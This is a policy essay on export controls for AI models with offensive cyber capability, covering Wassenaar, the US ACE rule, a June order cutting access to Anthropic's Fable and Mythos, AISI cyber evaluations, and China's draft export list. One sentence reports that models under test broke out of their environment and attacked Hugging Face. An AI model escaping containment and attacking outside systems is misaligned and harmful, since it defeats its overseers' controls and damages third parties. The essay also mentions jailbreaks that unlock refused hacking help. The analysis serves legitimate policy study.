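The worry about hacking tools is the closest match to the worry about Fable. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, activists discovered that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the common list (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

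Under this definition, intrusion software is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. The members controlled the systems people use to create, operate and deliver this software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

Defenders use the same tools as attackers. When a bank hires someone to test its network, that person tries what an attacker would try. The bank's consent is what distinguishes the test from an attack, and inspecting the code won't reveal it. Just Security noted at the time that the wording of the controls didn't clearly separate commercial spyware such as FinFisher from information about vulnerabilities, or even from programs that update themselves.

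The American draft rule, proposed in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), made this worse by requiring a license for exports to every country but Canada, with almost no exceptions. It expressly covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and products for testing network defenses. BIS would by default deny a license for any tool that supported zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

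Almost 300 comments came in, many of them hostile. Microsoft warned that people responding to an attack would need an export license before exchanging the information needed to fix a newly found flaw. An engineer in Texas who found a flaw in a program maintained in Germany might have had to wait for government approval before telling the maintainer how an attacker could use it.

BIS didn't have to ask for comments, because rules on foreign affairs are exempt from the usual legal requirement to do so. It asked anyway, so it heard about the problem before the rule stopped anyone's work. In June 2026, by contrast, defenders learned of the order when they lost access.

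### The 2017 revision and the American rule

BIS dropped the draft, and American negotiators went back to the other Wassenaar members to seek narrower wording. They failed in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. One of their technical advisers was Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Fable.

 

The revised list made three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes:

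- It covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that communicates with it.
- It exempts technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.
- It exempts products that only deliver basic updates.

BIS then wrote its own rule, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original Wassenaar decision. The rule puts hacking tools on the control list, but a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets most sales go ahead without a license.

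| Who receives the hacking tool | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A private security company in France | No |
| A government agency in China or Russia | Yes |
| A private company in China or Russia | Yes, except for disclosing vulnerabilities, responding to attacks, or certain favored customers |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| Anyone who the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use it on a system without the owner's permission | Yes |

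The last row addresses the problem that made the 2015 draft fail. BIS asked whether the owner of the target had agreed, instead of trying to distinguish attack from defense in the code. The rule does not cover published software. For releases to foreigners inside the United States, ACE restricts people acting for certain governments but not private employees, so a Chinese engineer at a private company in Boston can use the tool.

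One company still objected that exporters who work with outside researchers, including strangers who report flaws for a reward, would sometimes have to find out whether those people were working for a government. In the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), BIS kept the requirement because those governments could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries. It also closed a loophole that let exporters add encryption to a hacking tool and ship it under the more generous encryption exception. Based on 980 shipments made in 2020 under the list entries that already existed, BIS estimated that 120 would need a license.

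The rule probably doesn't cover Fable itself, because a general-purpose model is not specially designed to run hacking tools. Some of Fable's answers might count as technology for developing intrusion software, but a patch sent to a program's maintainers looks like the vulnerability disclosure that the 2017 revision exempts.

An order modeled on ACE would have let a French hospital keep using Fable to repair its software while barring Russian military intelligence. Anthropic would have had to tell the two apart, which is harder for Anthropic than for a company that sells a specialized tool to a few hundred customers.

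It is less clear that the controls have protected dissidents. The European Union put intrusion software on its own control list in 2015, but Hinck notes that European companies continued to be exposed for selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments. License requirements stop sales only if officials refuse licenses and catch sellers who don't apply.

### Whether controls on software always fail

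The encryption controls failed to keep strong encryption away from people determined to have it. Anyone with a copy of PGP could make another, and the copies kept working without any help from the program's American author. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software from published mathematics.

The controls did affect people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. For years many of them got deliberately weakened export versions, which may have been useful to intelligence agencies. The Department of Commerce maintained that the control achieved its purpose, but it defined that purpose as denying exports that would harm American interests, not as keeping encryption out of foreign hands. In 2015, 15 years after the government had dropped this 1990s control, researchers showed that it was still making people less safe, because attackers could trick modern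 browsers and websites into using the weakened encryption.

Export limits on computers eroded as those on encryption did, even though computers can't be copied like software. In both cases, buyers could assemble a substitute from things the government didn't control. This is easier with software, but that doesn't fully explain why the controls eroded.

AI systems differ a great deal in this respect, depending on what the developer hands over.

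| What the developer provides | Can a user pass on a working copy? | Can the developer stop later use? |
|---|---|---|
| Published code or open weights | Yes | No |
| Closed weights, sent to one customer | Yes, if the customer leaks or loses them | Not reliably |
| A hosted model | No, though its answers can help train another model | Yes |

The usual lesson applies to open weights because, like PGP, they can be copied freely. It doesn't apply to hosted models, since no user had a working copy of Fable or Mythos after Anthropic switched them off. A control on hosted access can still fail because of false accounts, distillation or a competing model.

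The difference also changes what a design condition can achieve. Key recovery required companies to rebuild their products, customers to buy them and approved agents to hold the keys, and anyone with an older program could ignore all of it. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable on its own servers, and every user got the new version at once. The classifier also burdens customers less than key recovery would have, because it refuses some legitimate requests but doesn't give a foreign government a way to read their messages.

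Officials can therefore relax a control on a hosted model sooner than one on weights. If they relax it too early, the provider can shut the model off again, which limits the damage to what people did with it in the meantime. Once a developer has published weights, officials can't correct the mistake by restoring the control.

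## Substitutes, allies and China's own controls

Anthropic could switch Fable off in June, but a hacker who lost it could still use another company's model or download an open one. Officials had the same problem with computers, and when they raised the export limits, it was usually because comparable machines were available from other countries.

The security case for cutting off access depends on three premises:

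1. The capability is scarce, so people who lose the restricted model can't get the same help elsewhere.
2. Rivals won't match it soon, so the restriction buys a useful amount of time.
3. Losing access hurts attackers more than defenders.

Restricting access to a model doesn't stop anyone from getting a capability that isn't scarce, and it stops people only briefly if rivals are about to match that capability. If defenders lose more than attackers do, even a perfectly enforced restriction makes everyone less safe.

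### How scarce the capability was

OpenAI was also a supplier in June, and the order that month did not cover its GPT-5.5 model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), names GPT-5.5 and an early version of Mythos as two closed models whose hacking skills had jumped sharply by April. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis (2026), cites a New York Times report that some officials later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

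The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter too, but Chinese open-weight models are harder to control because no American official can have them switched off. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16. It later published the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026).

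AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking.

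The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking all the way through it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

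Kimi K3's 32% must have come from intermediate stages, since the model never achieved full code execution. The most dangerous capability was therefore scarce in July, but the ability to break into a small, badly defended network was less scarce. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 of them has about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that a comparable run of GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. However, the one-in-ten rate is based on a single success in ten trials, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a real company might notice the failed attempts.

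The American models ran without their system-level safeguards in these tests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares what Kimi K3 would do for anyone with what the American models would do for someone who had bypassed those safeguards. An ordinary criminal seeking an exploit in late July may have found Kimi K3 more useful, because it would try, while Anthropic had set Fable to refuse. The June order kept a scarce capability from such a person only if he had a jailbreak that could unlock it.

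### How long a lead lasts

AISI measures the gap in months by matching each open model to an older closed model with similar performance. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like the best closed models from February on short hacking tasks, and like a closed model from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI concluded that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its methods to get the most out of them.

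If the lag stays at four to seven months, open models will match Fable between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI warned against this kind of projection, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched all came out before the jump in April. Kimi K3's results support the warning. The model came out three months after the early version of Mythos but could not complete a single exploit.

The lead also varies by skill. By late July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and so had Kimi K3, though less reliably than the best of the four. Restricting any one of these models would have done little to delay attacks on small, weakly defended networks. The open models could not yet achieve full code execution, so a restriction could cause a longer delay for attacks that require it.

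A lead of a few months can still be valuable, because defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar models. Suppose the lead is five months and a bank needs three months with the model to find and fix the worst flaws in its systems. The bank would finish two months before attackers get a similar model if it had access from the first day, but one month after if an order delayed its access by three months.

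### What defenders lost in June

The June order took both models from defenders and attackers. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that it handicapped defenders without deterring attackers. She expects Chinese models with fewer safeguards to match Fable within months.

Attackers can probably switch models more easily than defenders. A ransomware gang can download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, while a German bank has to consider its regulator, its security department and its contracts before giving a Chinese model access to its code. But defenders use open models too. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

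There is also a good argument for keeping some models from the public. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender may have hundreds to fix. Giving vetted defenders a head start therefore makes sense, and that was the purpose of Project Glasswing. But the order cut off those defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. The third premise is much more plausible for a control that exempts them from the beginning.

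The 18-day order probably did limited damage, because Fable was so new and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a company can fix without an advanced model. A longer order would have done more harm, especially to organizations that had started to rely on Mythos. Officials have not publicly identified any attack that the order prevented.

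### The "kill switch" debate

Many European politicians took the order as proof that the United States could turn off their technology whenever it liked. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Bracy reports that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony.

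Christakis collects these reactions and argues that they misread the episode, because the exclusion of allies was a side effect of the law officials chose. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and seemed content when the company did so. They needed a legal tool that worked within hours, and Christakis finds no clear power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The Defense Production Act, for example, is mainly for making companies fill government orders, not for making them recall products. Export control was available, but it applies to foreigners, including those in allied countries.

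He also points out the irony that European governments have long argued the state should be able to act when a powerful AI model looks unsafe, and would have been under pressure to act on a similar warning themselves. But he doesn't defend how Washington intervened, since it gave its allies no notice and sorted users by nationality instead of by the threat they posed. A former American official quoted by the Times called it "absurd" that the United States would let China buy advanced chips while stopping Canadians from using a leading model.

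Christakis is persuasive about the original order, and officials may not have meant it to cut off Europe. His argument fits the partial return of Mythos 5 on June 26 less well, because the approved list consisted of American institutions and Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

The motive makes little practical difference to a hospital in Lyon. Christakis himself says the dependence is real and that countries well beyond Europe share it. He thinks such decisions need better procedures, and he warns Europeans against giving up on American models because that would weaken their own defenders.

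### What other countries can build

Some governments were already trying to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. Canada published a national AI strategy in the week of the order, promising new alliances to give Canadians a choice of AI tools. The order didn't cause either plan, but it gave their supporters a much better example of the risk of depending on foreign suppliers.

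Most countries cannot train a competitor to Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. At those rates, if the most advanced model costs €1 billion today (an invented figure), its counterpart in three years will cost between €8 billion and €43 billion. A country that pays for only one model will soon have an outdated one.

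Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mix of measures:

- agreements that guarantee access to foreign models
- the ability to run models on domestic computers
- open-weight models as a backup
- shared capacity with neighboring countries
- training and keeping skilled people
- ordinary cybersecurity, such as prompt patching

Running an open model domestically costs far less than training one. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips could barely hold the weights, and serving many users would take more. A national health service can afford that. But the chips are American too, so the country would still be subject to US export controls when it wanted to buy more. It would have more warning, though, because the chips it had already installed would keep working.

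An access agreement would be useful mainly if it dealt with emergencies. It could require the United States to give an allied government a few days' notice before cutting off access, or let named hospitals and power companies keep using a model while access was suspended for everyone else. The 2025 rule on model weights had an exception for companies from allied countries, so American officials have written something similar before. But the United States might break such a promise when it was most alarmed, which is also when an ally would most need the promise kept.

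American companies also have reason to worry about this. In September 2026 an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia opposed a bill to require tracking mechanisms on AI chips, arguing that it would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted" (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Chipmakers would say that about most restrictions on chips, but what happened in June gave foreign customers a concrete reason to distrust U.S. products.

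### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The United States faced a similar situation with satellite navigation. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let anyone with a receiver use it, but until May 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so a position could be off by as much as 100 meters. When President Clinton ended this, he said the United States could still deny the signal in specific regions if its security required it.

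The European Union built its own system, Galileo, anyway. Galileo's supporters argued that Europe could not let its transport and security depend on a service that a foreign military controlled. European governments approved the project in the early 2000s, and it began offering services in December 2016. China launched the first satellites of its BeiDou system in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020.

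Europe committed to Galileo even after the United States improved the civilian GPS signal, because the United States could still take GPS away. Lifting the controls on Fable may do just as little to reassure allies, since Lutnick kept the power to reimpose them. The alternatives to GPS also reduced what the United States could gain by denying it. Most new phones can combine signals from several satellite systems, so their navigation would keep working without GPS.

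In some ways AI is harder to replace than GPS. A navigation satellite does the same job for more than a decade, but a two-year-old language model is of little use for finding today's software flaws. Europe could finish building Galileo, but it would have to keep developing new models to compete with Fable. In another way AI is much easier to replace, because model weights can be downloaded. A government that wants a backup for Fable can start with published weights this week, and the best of these are Chinese.

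### Why customers choose Chinese models

Developers around the world are turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that these models have become more capable since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025.

Open models can be much cheaper to use. When AISI ran its simulated attacks, a full attempt cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so it wasn't the best value for every purpose. AISI also says that a company can run an open model privately, without sending its data to the developer, and adapt it to particular tasks, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it later.

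Companies that use Chinese open models take on some risk, because nobody can easily inspect the trillions of numbers that make up a model for hidden behavior. But if the United States barred those models without a good American open model to replace them, it would push companies back toward closed models, which officials can cut off access to by letter.

### What China's draft covers

As these models spread abroad, Chinese officials were deciding how much control to keep over them. On October 16, 2026, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published *Announcement No. 48* (2026), a draft revision of China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

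China would ban some exports outright, including technology for AI that generates and alters malicious code, according to the question-and-answer page that its Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the same day. The ban would also cover models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents built for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure.

Other technologies would need a license, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the skill at issue in the Fable dispute. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a license whatever their size, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, also lists designs for certain stacked AI chips.

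The journalist Rong Zhihui (2026), in *China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, an article in Chinese, sets out three technical tests for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if it meets any one of them:

- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first test uses the same number as the abandoned American entry for model weights. The parameter test can catch models that use only part of their weights for each token, whose training compute is small for their size. The ranking test moves with the technology, so it avoids the problem that undermined the old computer limits. However, a developer can't tell from its own records whether it will be in the top ten, and the answer may depend on whose ranking officials use.

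The effect on open models would be slight. The announcement excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies* (2026), also in Chinese, reports that future open releases would qualify for an automatic license. Rong finds that Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. Of the three, only ERNIE 5.0 is ineligible for the public technology exemption, because it is closed.

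Public comments closed on November 15, but the policy's registration requirement took effect on the first day. Until the final list applies, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must report the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the price. The requirement also covers transfers already under way, and each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

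The rule on foreign control seems to reflect the case of Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent. In 2025 the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that the deal was over. Rong links that episode to the October draft.

By October 22 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The account said they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds more like approval than registration. The announcement calls only for companies to submit information. But if officials can delay or refuse a registration in practice, registration already works as a license.

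### Why China left hosted access alone

China's draft would not affect an ordinary foreign user of a Chinese chatbot. The ministry says that letting people abroad use a restricted model through a programming interface, app, website or online software service is not a technology export, and neither is putting a lightweight version on their devices. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The exemption refers to restricted models, so it doesn't clearly cover models in the banned category.

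Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters. A student in Nairobi can use it through an app. If a Brazilian bank wants a copy on its own servers, the laboratory needs a license to provide one. If the laboratory puts the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it may get the license automatically, because it keeps control of the servers. If it publishes the weights, which also qualifies for an automatic license, the Brazilian bank can download them.

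| Transaction | China's draft | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner uses a hosted model | Not an export, for restricted models | No published rule, but Commerce treated it as an export in June |
| A developer sends closed weights to a foreign customer | License needed above the thresholds | No list entry, but BIS can require a license by letter |
| A developer publishes weights | Automatic license | Generally exempt once public |
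| A data center abroad rents computing power to foreigners | Automatic license for technology exported to Chinese companies' own centers | License for advanced chips going to certain countries or serving certain customers |

The draft is much closer to the American rule of January 2025 than to the June order. Both the draft and the American rule restrict closed weights, treat open weights leniently and do not restrict users of hosted models. This approach is simpler to enforce, since a developer knows which companies it sends its weights to.

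The two governments also chose to control different layers because they feared different things. In June, American officials feared what someone might do with Fable's answers, which a control on weights would not have restricted. Chinese officials are trying to keep ownership and know-how at home while their companies win customers abroad. One Chinese trade expert told the Global Times that the list would keep cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries.

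The ministry also says the controls are meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. But they would do little to stop foreign customers from misusing a restricted model. If a criminal abroad asked the Shanghai laboratory's hosted model to look for flaws in a hospital's software, the export rules would not stop the model from answering, and the laboratory would have to rely on its own safeguards to catch him.

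Chinese officials have considered going further and limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. The commerce ministry discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies in July, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* (2026). The October draft did not include those limits. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models both more capable and more politically exposed as a backup than people assume. If Beijing stopped approving open releases, a hospital in Lyon that already ran Kimi K3 could keep its copy, but it might never get the next version.
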